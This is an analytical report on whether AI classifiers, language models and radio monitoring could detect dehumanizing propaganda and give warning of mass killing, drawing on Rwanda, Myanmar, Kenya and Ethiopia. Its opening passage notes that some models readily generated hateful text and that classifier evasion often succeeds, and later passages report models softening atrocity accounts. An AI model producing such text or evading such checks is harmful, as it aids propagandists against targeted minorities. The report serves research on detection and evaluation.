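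Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and broadly confirmed the original findings, but thought that bias in the data had led to slight overestimates. They could not extend the comparison to newer OpenAI models, because GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts in 1,836 attempts each. The version of GPT-4 they used also produced none, while Mistral's small open-weight model produced 1,253. So most of the AI-written hateful text that reaches classifiers may come from models with weak safeguards, which are not necessarily the ones that write best. People who try to evade classifiers can often succeed, and a newer version of OpenAI's classifier was only slightly harder to evade.

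### Languages with little text, and radio

Tonneau and colleagues' classifiers performed particularly badly in non-European languages. In a simulation of human review guided by classifiers, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German. A comparable result in Arabic required at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifiers ranked them less well. Classifiers may also perform badly in Burmese and Kinyarwanda, which have far less digital text than Arabic.

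Becker and colleagues cite other work with mixed findings. One moderation system improved results across 17 languages, but tests in low-resource Southeast Asian languages found persistent failures, especially with slang and implied hatred, which a propagandist would also use to avoid attention.

With enough work, researchers can transfer methods to a smaller language. *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine* (2024) adapted existing English methods to Slovene newspapers, with help from models trained on other languages. But a test that includes a low-resource language doesn't always show whether a model can read it. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) gave models instructions in Burmese and Lingala, but the human rights reports they analysed were in English.

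Radio adds another difficulty, because someone has to turn the sound into text. A speech recognizer normally needs many hours of recordings with transcripts, which don't exist for most languages. Jacobs (2023), in *Multilingual Acoustic Word Embeddings For Zero-Resource Languages*, avoided transcription altogether when searching Kenyan radio for hate speech in Swahili. The method works much like Mendelsohn and colleagues' comparison of word vectors, but with sounds:

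1. A model trained on several well-documented languages turns each stretch of speech into a vector, so that two recordings of the same word end up close together.
2. Somebody supplies recordings of the words to look for, less than a minute of audio in total.
3. The system searches the broadcasts for stretches whose vectors are close to those of the recordings.

In controlled tests, this approach did worse than a speech recognizer trained on just five minutes of transcribed Swahili, but on real broadcasts it nearly matched one trained on 30 hours. Jacobs also found that training on related languages helps a great deal. A model trained on a tenth of the data, all from a related language, beat one trained on all the available data from unrelated languages. Kinyarwanda and Swahili are both Bantu languages, so Swahili recordings might give a Kinyarwanda system a useful start.

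The system only matches sounds, so a Kinyarwanda speaker would still have had to listen to every *gukora* it found on RTLM to judge what the word meant there. That would have been much less work than listening to everything, but the system would not have helped the foreign listening stations that were out of RTLM's range.

### From short posts to an hour of propaganda

None of these tests used RTLM transcripts, Nazi newspapers or the Myanmar military's posts. Most used English texts of a few sentences or less. In Saffari and colleagues' tests, people had written or altered the entries to make them difficult for earlier classifiers. Those entries have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

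The meaning of a sentence in a radio broadcast can depend on something said much earlier. A presenter might describe a rebel attack, read out a list of names, play a song and then tell listeners to get to work. If a monitoring system splits the hour into pieces the length of a two-sentence post, the call to get to work will look harmless. Current language models can process a transcript of the whole hour at once, which should help, but we can't estimate how much from Saffari and colleagues' results.

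Errors also accumulate from one processing step to the next. If a speech recognizer correctly captures 80% of the dangerous passages in a broadcast, translation into English preserves the meaning of 80% of those, and a classifier catches 80% of the rest, the system will find only 51% of the passages, assuming the errors are independent. The errors may well be correlated, because all three steps can fail on an obscure allusion, while all three may handle a plainly shouted slur correctly. The system would then catch the crudest broadcasts but miss the subtle ones that came earlier.

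Skipping the translation would remove one source of error, but only if the model reads the original language well. Startsev's classifier for the Azerbaijani president's website suggests that this can work for some sources, although one leader's formal prose is much more uniform than radio talk.

Analysts could also give the model a glossary of local terms, since definitions helped GPT-4o so much with antisemitic tropes. A glossary for Rwanda compiled in 1993 would certainly have included *inyenzi*, which *Kangura* was already printing. But it might well have omitted "work", and the model would then have missed that meaning until someone who followed the station noticed it and added it.

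## Can a rise in such language give useful warning of mass violence?

A rise in dehumanizing rhetoric probably can't predict mass killing by itself, but it may help analysts decide which of the countries already at risk need attention first. Even a classifier that never mislabelled a post would show only what people are saying. To forecast violence, analysts also need to know how often such talk leads to killing.

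### How the Early Warning Project ranks countries

The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, produces the best-known forecast of mass killing. It has ranked countries every year since 2014 by their risk of a new mass killing, but it does not directly use speech to do so. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group.

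According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), the model looks for countries that resemble those where mass killings began a year or two later. It uses more than 30 inputs, including population, infant mortality, recent coups, battle deaths, past mass killings and bans on political parties. A logistic regression combines them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

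Here *p* is the probability of a new mass killing over two years, each *x* is an input, and each *b* is a weight that the model learned from data going back to 1960. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. The method shrinks the weights of inputs that add little, to keep the model from fitting coincidences in the data. An input can help predict mass killings without causing them. Population is an example, because large countries have had more mass killings.

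The Early Warning Project's latest list, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, covers 2025 and 2026. Myanmar is first, followed by Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea. Myanmar's rank reflects the risk of a mass killing with a new perpetrator or a new group of victims, not the continuation of existing killings. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* gives India's risk as 7.5%, the highest of any country without a mass killing already under way, so even a country near the top of the list will most likely not have a new mass killing.

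When the project tested its model on later years, about two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were among the 30 it ranked highest. Thirty countries picked at random from 168 would have included only 18% of them on average. The record of real-time forecasts is shorter. The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) reported that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had all ranked among the highest-risk countries before mass killings began there, but cautioned that there had been too few cases to judge the model. Myanmar ranked first when the project launched publicly in 2015, according to Quartz's *Researchers have mapped countries with high risk of state-led mass atrocities*. The attacks of August 2017 came about two years later.

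The model is much better at showing where a mass killing might happen than when. Pakistan has been in the top ten every year since 2014. The 2025–26 ranking relies on data from 2024, so it could not reflect a crisis that began in 2025. Small adjustments to the model can also change rankings sharply. They moved South Sudan from 86th to 18th in one year, although its data had hardly changed.

Speech could in principle supply the missing information about timing, since people post and broadcast every day. The Early Warning Project considers dangerous speech potentially useful but leaves it out of its model because nobody has suitable data. The data would have to cover nearly every country, go back decades, and come from people whose judgments were not influenced by knowing where killings later happened. The model does include one rating that partly reflects what leaders say, because it depends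 in part on whether they approve of or incite political killings. In the 2024–25 assessment, changing Bangladesh's rating to systematic killing with leaders' approval would have raised its risk from 4.9% to 8%.

### What ViEWS forecasts

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in fighting that involves a government. It issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. According to Uppsala University, it also covers small squares of territory within Africa and the Middle East. Its inputs include past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions.

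PRIO (2025) forecast about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan for 2026. When it made the forecast, researchers had already recorded 59,600 deaths in Ukraine and 7,200 in Sudan for 2025, and PRIO says its forecasts tend to be conservative. The forecasts also leave out civilians killed away from the fighting, so they would exclude most victims of a genocide like Rwanda's.

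ViEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Most wars that are deadly one year are still deadly the next, so these results are less impressive than they sound. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model based solely on past patterns of violence. Only ViEWS's best combination of models outperformed it, and by a small margin.

That simple model's scores also show how a forecast can look better than it is. Its AUC was 0.93, which means that, given one place and month with conflict and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the one with conflict 93% of the time. But its average precision was only 0.27, so roughly a quarter of its alarms were right, averaged over the possible cut-offs. The two figures differ so much because peaceful places far outnumber violent ones.

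### What news text and language models add

A model that relies on past violence has little information to use in a country that has been peaceful for years. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, tested whether newspapers could help. In their data, almost 90% of conflicts started within two years of an earlier one. For a country with no conflict deaths in ten years, the risk in any month was about 0.2%.

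They used more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. A program grouped the words into 30 topics, such as trade or terrorism, and another program used each country's mix of topics to forecast whether armed conflict would kill anybody there in the following month. For each forecast, they used only data that would have been available at the time. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

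| | All cases | No conflict deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In countries with no recent violence, all of the warning came from the topics newspapers covered, not from hate speech. Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism before these conflicts as in peaceful months, and less about subjects such as trade and the economy. A single death counted as conflict, which is a far lower threshold than a mass killing.

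Language models can use more information from a text than its topics. In *From Newswire to Nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) trained two such models on digests of news reports about 25 pairs of armed opponents to predict whether fighting would escalate, level off, decline or stop within the next six months. They report that the models' forecasts were better than forecasts based on conflict history alone. But all 25 pairs were already among the most heavily reported in the world, so the experiment can't show whether the models could predict a new conflict.

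General-purpose models have done badly when simply asked for a forecast. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 a country's name and a 30-day period and asked whether deaths would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries, including Myanmar, that English-language media covered least relative to the amount of violence there. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred there.

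Both models seem to have judged countries by reputation. A simple regression on eleven figures about recent violence scored an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o, which did no better than a program that always answers yes. The comparison was unfair because the regression had recent data and the models had only a country's name and a date. But when Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. Both models date from 2024, and today's models would probably make better use of the counts. Even the regression was far from reliable, and in the least-covered countries 71% of its alarms were false.

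Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, had earlier given GPT-4 summaries of recent news along with figures on violence. The average error in its forecasts of monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 for Iran but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The biggest reported improvement, for Israel, is doubtful because GPT-4's scores with the news are identical, to the last digit, to those of the much weaker Llama 2 without it. Somebody probably copied one set into the wrong table.

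Hostile language can also distort the records of violence that forecasts rely on. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had small open-weight models sort reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles and attacks on civilians. Adding phrases that made one side sound illegitimate changed a model's answer in up to 67% of cases in Cameroon and 34% in Nigeria. The answers of two models retrained on African conflict data changed much less. If a warning system used the less stable models and relied on a partisan press to measure both hostile speech and attacks, it could count the same propaganda twice.

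### Why most alarms would be false

New mass killings are so rare that even a good warning signal based on rhetoric would mostly raise false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how well such a signal performs. Suppose each of 160 countries has a 1% chance of a new mass killing in a given year. (The Early Warning Project's historical average is 1.4%, and its forecasts for 2024–25 work out to about 0.8% a year.) Suppose also that a rise in dehumanizing rhetoric precedes 80% of new mass killings, and that a similar rise occurs in 10% of the countries where no mass killing follows.

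An analyst could apply the signal to every country or only to the 30 that a model like the Early Warning Project's ranks highest. If those 30 account for two-thirds of new mass killings, each has, on average, about a 3.6% chance of one starting in a given year.

| | All 160 countries | 30 high-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| New mass killings expected in a year | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Flagged correctly (80% of these) | 1.3 | 0.9 |
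| Flagged wrongly (10% of the other countries) | 15.8 | 2.9 |
| All flags | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 23% |

In both columns, the signal is eight times as likely to appear before a mass killing as in a country where none follows, so it multiplies the odds of a mass killing by eight. In the whole world, this raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, which is still a small chance. In the high-risk countries, the chance starts higher and rises to nearly one in four. But the analyst then ignores the other 130 countries, so the system finds only about 53% of all new mass killings instead of 80%.

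The 23% figure assumes that false flags are no more common in high-risk countries than elsewhere, which is probably wrong. Wars and coups put a country on the list of 30 high-risk countries, and they also make politicians and frightened citizens talk more about enemies. If the rhetoric rose in 30% of the listed countries where no mass killing followed, only 9% of the flags among the 30 countries would be correct. The signal would then add little to the ranking.

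Whether 23%, or even 7.5%, is good enough depends on what people do with a flag. Mueller and Rauh argue that the cut-off should be lower the more harm a missed conflict does compared with an unnecessary intervention. A 7.5% chance of mass killing justifies asking someone who speaks the language to spend a week reading local posts, but it would be a poor reason to impose sanctions. For half of the flags to be right in the worldwide example, the signal could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of countries, and hate speech is probably too common to be that specific.

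### Kenya in 2013

After Kenya's 2007 election, violence killed more than 1,200 people and drove more than 600,000 from their homes. Before the next election, held in March 2013, the Kenyan technology groups iHub and Ushahidi set up Umati, a project to monitor dangerous speech online. iHub's *Umati* (2013) describes five monitors, later six, who read blogs, Facebook, Twitter and newspapers in English, Swahili, the slang Sheng and several of Kenya's ethnic languages. For each hostile statement, they filled in a form based on Benesch's framework, noting details such as who was speaking, how people had responded, and whether it called for violence.

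According to iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015), the monitors collected more than 7,000 statements in eight months. One in four called for killing, beating or evicting people because of the group they belonged to. *Kenyan Authorities in the Dock Over Hate Speech*, an article by the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, reports that dangerous speech rose sharply as the vote approached, and that calls to kill increased sharply in March, while Kenyans waited for the courts to settle the result.

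The election was generally peaceful. iHub concluded that online hate speech alone is not a reliable sign of coming violence, though it can reveal tensions that people also express offline.

The warning in Kenya may have helped prevent violence, so it can't simply be counted as a false alarm. Umati passed the most dangerous statements to a citizen reporting network that could alert the police, and the Kenyan authorities were prosecuting more hate speech than before. The politics had also changed, as Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose communities had fought each other in 2007–08, were now running together. Nobody can tell from one election which of these mattered. Any record of warnings would have this problem, because a warning that prevents violence looks the same afterwards as one that was wrong.

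The rise is also hard to interpret. Umati added a sixth monitor in February 2013, just before the peak, so the extra monitoring may explain some of the increase. Hate speech had also moved from text messages to social media since the previous election, according to *Digital Dangers*, a report by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Someone who monitored only social media could mistake that move for a rise in hatred. Umati's one-in-four figure is a share of the hostile statements it collected, not of everything Kenyans wrote, so it doesn't measure how common such calls were.

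### Why studying only genocides misleads

Most research on dehumanizing rhetoric starts with a genocide and looks back at what people said beforehand. All 20 campaigns that Saucier and Akers studied, for instance, were campaigns of mass killing. Such studies can estimate what share of mass killings followed dehumanizing rhetoric, but not how often the rhetoric appears and no mass killing follows. A researcher who had studied only Rwanda, for example, would have expected Kenya to end in mass killing.

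In the worldwide example, ten years would produce about 16 new mass killings, 13 of them after a rise in the rhetoric, and about 158 rises with no mass killing afterwards. A historian who studied only the mass killings would miss those 158 rises, and might reasonably conclude that the rhetoric is a strong warning sign because it preceded four out of five of the killings.

The error gets worse the more common the rhetoric is. Beyond Conflict's *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization*, which summarizes five years of surveys by the peacebuilding organization, reports that people in every cultural setting surveyed strongly dehumanized at least one group. If that is true everywhere, dehumanization precedes every genocide, but finding it in a society doesn't help predict whether one will happen there.

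To correct this, researchers would need speech data from countries that looked equally dangerous but stayed peaceful, collected by the same method. Very few such records exist, because most monitoring projects cover one country around one election. UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023) describes a UN-funded project for early detection of hate speech and incitement before Kenya's 2022 election. But the project's results can't simply continue Umati's series, because Kenyans had moved to other platforms by then. Search for Common Ground's *Social Media Listening Analysis* (2022), which covers the same election, says its team had to build a tool to get data from TikTok and left some posts in local languages untranslated.

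The Sentinel Project, a Canadian group that works to prevent genocide, created Hatebase, an online catalogue of hateful terms by language and place. Hatebase could have provided a longer record, but it appears to have shut down. Even if it were still running, it would not have solved the problem, because a list of terms misses coded or polite messages.

Radio is harder to monitor than social media, but the UN has done it. In 2015 a UN Global Pulse team in Kampala began building a tool that recorded Ugandan stations and turned speech in Luganda, Acholi and Ugandan English into searchable text. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, estimates that these stations broadcast about 7.5 million words a day. The Migration Data Portal's *Understanding public attitudes towards refugees with radio content analysis* describes how the team used the tool to study attitudes towards refugees from South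 Sudan. The team later used it to find rumours about COVID-19. UN Global Pulse presents the tool as an aid to development and humanitarian work, and nobody seems to have tested whether its output could forecast violence. But if a similar tool had existed in Rwanda in 1993, researchers would now have a dated record of what both RTLM and the state broadcaster aired.

But a method that works on one source may fail on another. *AI Application Gives Users Real-Time Feedback on the Level of Peace* (2026) describes programs that learned to estimate a country's level of peace from the language of its online news. They were about 97% accurate on articles from the same collection as their training articles and about 70% accurate on a different collection of news, and they did not work at all on YouTube videos. Anyone who identified warning signs in newspapers would have to test them again on radio.

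### What might make the signal better

Changes in the amount of dehumanizing language should be more informative than the amount itself. If some is always present, the useful comparison is between a country's speech this month and its own speech in earlier years. That requires measuring the same sources in the same way for a long time, which is another reason nine-month projects are of limited use. Even an increase doesn't always lead to mass violence, since the calls to kill increased in Kenya and the country still avoided it.

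Following political and military leaders takes less work than following everybody. Their speeches are public and dated, and leaders can give orders as well as opinions. Umati gave each statement two scores from 1 to 3, one for how inflammatory it was and one for the speaker's influence over the audience. It rated a highly inflammatory statement as moderately dangerous if the speaker had little influence, and as extremely dangerous if the speaker had more. Leaders can also have others speak for them, so a monitor that followed only official accounts in Myanmar would have missed the celebrity pages that the military secretly ran.

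Claims that another group is about to attack are a promising warning sign in theory, and Neilsen expects them to be more precise than dehumanization. Umati's results give some reason to doubt this. According to IWPR, a claim that the audience faced a serious threat from another group was the most common hallmark in the statements Umati had collected by November 2012, before an election that stayed peaceful. One country can't settle the matter, but Neilsen's argument needs peaceful cases like this one for comparison, and it includes none.

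Coordinated posting, like that of the Myanmar military's pages, might indicate an organized campaign rather than ordinary anger. But political parties and advertisers sometimes coordinate posts too, so coordination would be most informative when the posts also accuse or degrade a minority. No study has measured how often such coordination comes before mass killing.

Surveys could measure attitudes directly. Beyond Conflict proposes asking representative samples of a population how human they consider other groups, and says that most warning systems don't track this. Surveys avoid some of Umati's problems because their results don't depend on which platform is popular or how many monitors are reading. Beyond Conflict found that people who dehumanized a group more were also more willing to support harsh treatment of it. But this correlation across individuals doesn't show that mass killing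 becomes more likely when a country's average level of dehumanization rises. A government planning to attack a minority is also unlikely to allow surveys of attitudes toward that minority.

Combining several signals could help a great deal, but only if they are independent. Suppose an analyst in the example with 30 high-risk countries had two independent signals, each as good as the first, and raised an alarm only when both appeared. Then 70% of the alarms would be right, but they would catch only 64% of the mass killings in those countries. One speech by a president can produce more threats, more coordinated posts and worse survey answers in the same week, so those three measures together would be little more useful than one. Combining a speech signal with something quite different, such as troop movements or the distribution of weapons, would probably help more.

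### Requests to AI systems as a signal

A developer that monitors requests to its model might notice a campaign days or weeks before the posts appear. Requests can also reveal intentions that aren't clear from the finished text, as when one user asks for dozens of versions of the same murder report, each set in a different town.

The evidence so far consists of individual cases, such as OpenAI's discovery of the planned campaign against Japan's prime minister. That case shows that a developer can detect an influence operation through its own product, but not that a rise in such requests forecasts violence. No published study has compared requests with later killings.

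National totals of flagged requests would probably be a weak signal. Suppose, again for illustration, that people in a country make ten million requests a month, that propagandists make 100 of them, and that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. The developer would get about 10,000 false flags a month, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 100, so the propagandists' requests would not stand out. Detection would be even harder after any attack on a minority, when journalists, teachers and moderators would all ask about hateful material at once.

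Developers can detect suspicious requests more easily by looking at accounts instead of countries. A hundred requests for dehumanizing text from one user, or from ten accounts that share a payment card, would stand out even if the national total did not change. Developers are therefore more likely to find a particular operation than to measure public attitudes across a country, and they would still need somebody who knows the country to judge whether the operation is dangerous. They also would not see a campaign that used a downloaded model, so a month without suspicious requests would not be evidence that a minority was safe.

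## How can refusals, classifiers and monitoring be tested on historical cases?

Campaigners have run a simple historical test by submitting real hate speech from Myanmar and Ethiopia to Facebook to see whether it would agree to publish it. Nobody seems to have tested a language model, a classifier or a monitoring system on a past campaign month by month. Most of the material for such a test exists. The main obstacle is that today's models were trained on text that describes how each case ended.

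### The adverts that Facebook accepted

In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from a report by UN investigators and submitted them to Facebook as adverts in Burmese. Some called for killing Rohingya or compared them to animals. Others claimed that the Rohingya were not citizens of Myanmar, or referred to a "Muslim invasion". The group used adverts because Facebook reviews them before they appear, mainly with software, according to Global Witness' *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide against the Rohingya* (2022). Facebook accepted all eight. The group had scheduled them for a future date and deleted them once Facebook had decided, so nobody saw them.

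Global Witness then repeated the test in Amharic, the main language of Ethiopia, during the civil war there. *‘Now is the time to kill’* describes 12 examples from real Facebook posts, four against each of the country's three main ethnic groups. People had already reported all 12 posts to Facebook, and seven were no longer on the platform. Facebook accepted all 12 as adverts. Meta replied that it should not have approved them, but a week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved them within hours. If Facebook had removed the seven missing posts itself, it could have caught the seven matching adverts by comparing them with the text it had taken down.

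These were meant to be easy cases. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness said in the Associated Press' *Facebook's system approved dehumanizing hate speech* that the group had picked "the worst cases we could think of", with no coded language. Sharpe also conceded to reporters, in a story that the Daily Herald carried, that eight is not a big number. But it is big enough to support a rough conclusion. If Facebook had been catching 31% of adverts like these, it would have missed all eight about one time in twenty. For the 14 Amharic adverts, the equivalent figure is 19%. Facebook may therefore have been catching a minority of such adverts, but it is very unlikely to have been catching most of them. (This treats the adverts as a random sample of explicit hate speech, which they were not.)

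Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) also reports tests in other countries. In Kenya, Facebook immediately accepted ten hateful adverts in Swahili. It rejected ten in English for bad grammar and swearing, then accepted them after Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words. This suggests that the filter was detecting rude language and not calls for ethnic violence. In the United States, Facebook rejected at least some of the adverts in each test. Global Witness concludes that Meta puts more effort into moderation there. That may be right, but differences in content could explain part of the gap, because the American adverts contained election falsehoods and death threats against election workers.

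In all its tests, Global Witness submitted no harmless adverts for comparison, so a filter that rejected everything in Burmese would have got a perfect score. The Burmese and Amharic adverts were also pictures of text, so Facebook's software may have failed to read them rather than misjudged the words. Meta pointed out that it checks adverts again after they go live. Human Rights Myanmar measured how ordinary posts fare only in 2025–26, and the results for those might differ from the results for adverts. Because the examples were not in date order, the tests could not show whether Facebook would have noticed a campaign in time to act.

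### Audits of what models write about past atrocities

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models describe atrocities accurately. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and the other following a documented distortion, such as a government's denial. Five models then wrote about every event in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts, and three other models judged which account each answer resembled.

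With neutral instructions, between 10.6% and 31.6% of a model's answers failed to match the scholarly account. The models rarely denied events outright and more often softened them. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". When a model was told to give the distorted version, between 80.7% and 96.9% of its answers failed to match the scholarly account.

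The higher figures need some care because some of the formats were legitimate exercises, such as preparing one side of a debate, and the judges could mark a model down for doing the exercise without adding a correction. No historians took part, and people checked only 30 of the answers. Still, perpetrators usually deny atrocities while committing them, as the Myanmar police network did on Facebook, so a test of refusals should include requests to deny an atrocity as well as to encourage one.

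Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots, including Bing Chat and Bard, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The best combination of chatbot and language gave accurate answers about half the time. The chatbots did better on general questions about the Holocaust than on questions about lesser-known events such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. The answers date from September 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. The gap between well-known and lesser-known events matters more for a historical test, because it suggests that remembering the outcome will help a model far more with a famous genocide than with an obscure one.

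Neither audit shows whether a model would have recognised propaganda when it was new. A model could give the correct death toll for Babyn Yar, the ravine near Kyiv where German forces shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, and still fail to flag propaganda in a newspaper from the week before the massacre.

### A design for a fuller test

The design below is a proposal, although researchers in finance already use parts of it to test forecasts of share prices.

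1. Choose several campaigns of mass killing, and for each one choose a few countries that looked about as dangerous at the time but had no mass killing. A statistical model like the Early Warning Project's could supply the matches.
2. Collect dated speech from every case in the original language, from the same kinds of source.
3. Write down the definitions, the labels and the cut-offs before running any system.
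4. Give each system the material in date order, so that on any day it has only what an observer could have had by then.
5. Score the misses, the false positives and the lead time, and publish all three together.

The test needs the matched peaceful cases because genocides alone cannot show how often a system raises false alarms. Kenya in 2013 is an obvious choice because the election stayed peaceful and the Umati project labelled thousands of statements made before it. But a study with equal numbers of violent and peaceful cases would overstate how often any warning system's alarms are right, because mass violence is much rarer than that. In the earlier illustration, only 7.5% of the signal's alarms were right worldwide, but 89% would be right in a balanced study. Researchers should therefore adjust their results to the real base rate before they report how often an alarm is right.

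The labels are hard to define clearly. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert graded three written specifications of "hate-based rhetoric", two drafted by AI systems and one derived by the researchers from published academic work. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. This is one person's judgment, though the expert had done this kind of work before. A team should try out its definitions on a case that is not part of the test and revise them until its labellers mostly agree before freezing them. Labellers should also get the passages in random order with the dates removed, because a person who knows that a broadcast went out on 5 April 1994 will find it sinister.

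Date order applies to everything the system uses, including its glossary of coded words, which in 1993 might not have included "work". Researchers could run the test twice, once with a glossary compiled only from documents of the time and once with a modern one. The difference between the results would show how much of the system's success depended on hindsight.

Refusals, classifiers and monitoring do different jobs and need separate scores:

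| | Miss | False positive | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model extends or adapts the propaganda | The model refuses or softens a translation for a court | Earliest month whose material it declines to extend |
| Classifier | It leaves a dangerous passage unflagged | It flags a harmless passage | Date of the first dangerous passage it flags |
| Monitoring | Mass killing begins without an alarm | It raises an alarm in a matched case with no mass killing | Days from the first alarm to the first killings |

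Refusals are harder to test because an archive contains broadcasts, not requests, so researchers would have to write the requests themselves. They could take a passage from each month and ask the model to continue it or adapt it for another town, then ask it to translate the same passage faithfully for a prosecutor or explain it for a history class. A good model would refuse to continue or adapt the propaganda and would complete the other tasks in full. Researchers would also need a third category, besides refusal and compliance, for translations that soften the original. Testing passages from each month would also show whether a model would have refused to help RTLM in the autumn of 1993 or only once the broadcasts had become explicit.

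A monitoring system's lead time is informative only alongside its number of false alarms, because a system that raises an alarm every day always gives the longest possible warning.

### What the test would look like for Rwandan radio

Richards and colleagues' list of surviving transcripts has well-known gaps, but it is a workable base. Of its 365 Kinyarwanda files, 251 come from RTLM, 113 come from the state station Radio Rwanda, and one covers both, so researchers can compare the two stations. Some of the files come from well before the genocide. *Manipulating the Present to Recall the Past and Foretell the Future* (Gragg, 2012) is a thesis on RTLM broadcasts from October 1993 to April 1994.

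The record is uneven even in those months. The University of Texas holds the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda's *Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines Transcripts Collected by the UNICTR*, where one run of 20 tapes covers 11 January to 31 March 1994. Four of the tapes begin in January, one in February and 15 in March. If a monitor counted hostile passages, March would look alarming because it has more tape, so the monitor has to measure a rate, such as hostile passages per hour of broadcasting.

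Researchers would need the Kinyarwanda transcripts, which not every archive provides. France Génocide Tutsi, an online archive, publishes only French and English translations.

The papers of Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, provide a useful control. USMA Library's *Radio and the Genocide in Rwanda* describes transcripts that the mission's staff made of RTLM, Radio Rwanda and Radio Muhabura, the station of the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front. Radio Muhabura broadcast to some of the same people during the same war, so testing a filter on its transcripts would show how often the filter flags ordinary wartime talk. Many of the pages also have handwritten notes and highlighting. If the notes date from the mission, they record what a human observer found important at the time, and a machine should flag at least those passages.

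A filter that flags only explicit calls to kill or attack people would catch much of the worst material from the Rwandan genocide itself, including broadcasts that named people and said where to find them. It would probably catch very little from before 6 April 1994, and it would miss "go to work", a euphemism for killing.

The other filter also flags claims of a mortal threat and coded names from a list. The list could start with *inyenzi* and with *inkotanyi*, a name for the rebels. According to Richards and colleagues, a 1998 report for the tribunal's prosecutors also noted that the extremist media called Hutus *rubanda nyamwinshi*, "the majority people", and *mwene sebahinzi*, "the son of a farmer". These phrases mark who belongs and who does not, but they are easy to overlook because they flatter the audience and insult nobody.

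This broader filter would flag much innocent speech. A news bulletin on peace talks would mention the *inkotanyi*, and a politician arguing for elections might well appeal to the majority. *Gukora*, "to work", would appear in farming advice, and a journalist condemning the word *inyenzi* would have to use it. The filter would also flag true warnings, including any that Radio Muhabura gave about massacres of Tutsi. The labels would have to change over time too, because the meanings of *inyenzi* and *inkotanyi* shifted between the months before the genocide and its end.

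Suppose that researchers have 25 weeks of RTLM from before 6 April 1994, cut into 1,000 pieces of ten minutes each, and that Kinyarwanda speakers have labelled 60 of the pieces as dangerous. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented results | Explicit calls only | Plus threats and coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pieces flagged (of 60) | 3 | 45 |
| Harmless pieces flagged (of 940) | 2 | 150 |
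| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 23% |
| Time needed to hear every flagged piece | 50 minutes | 32.5 hours |

The narrow filter is much more precise, so a platform that deleted posts automatically might prefer it. But it is nearly useless for a warning system because it misses 57 of the 60 dangerous pieces. Three out of four pieces the broad filter flags are false alarms, but a Kinyarwanda speaker could listen to everything it flagged in about a week of work, compared with 167 hours for the full set.

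Monitoring adds a rule for turning flags into an alarm. Suppose the rule, fixed in advance, triggers an alarm after two consecutive weeks with at least four flagged pieces each that a listener has confirmed as dangerous. If the broad filter's 45 correct flags included one a week for the first 17 weeks and four a week in weeks 18 and 19, the alarm would come at the end of week 19, six weeks before the killing began. The narrow filter had only three correct flags in total, so it could never trigger the alarm.

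Anybody could pick a rule after the event that would have given six weeks' warning in Rwanda, so researchers would have to choose the rule using other countries, then run it on Rwanda once. They would also have to run it on the peaceful cases to count its false alarms.

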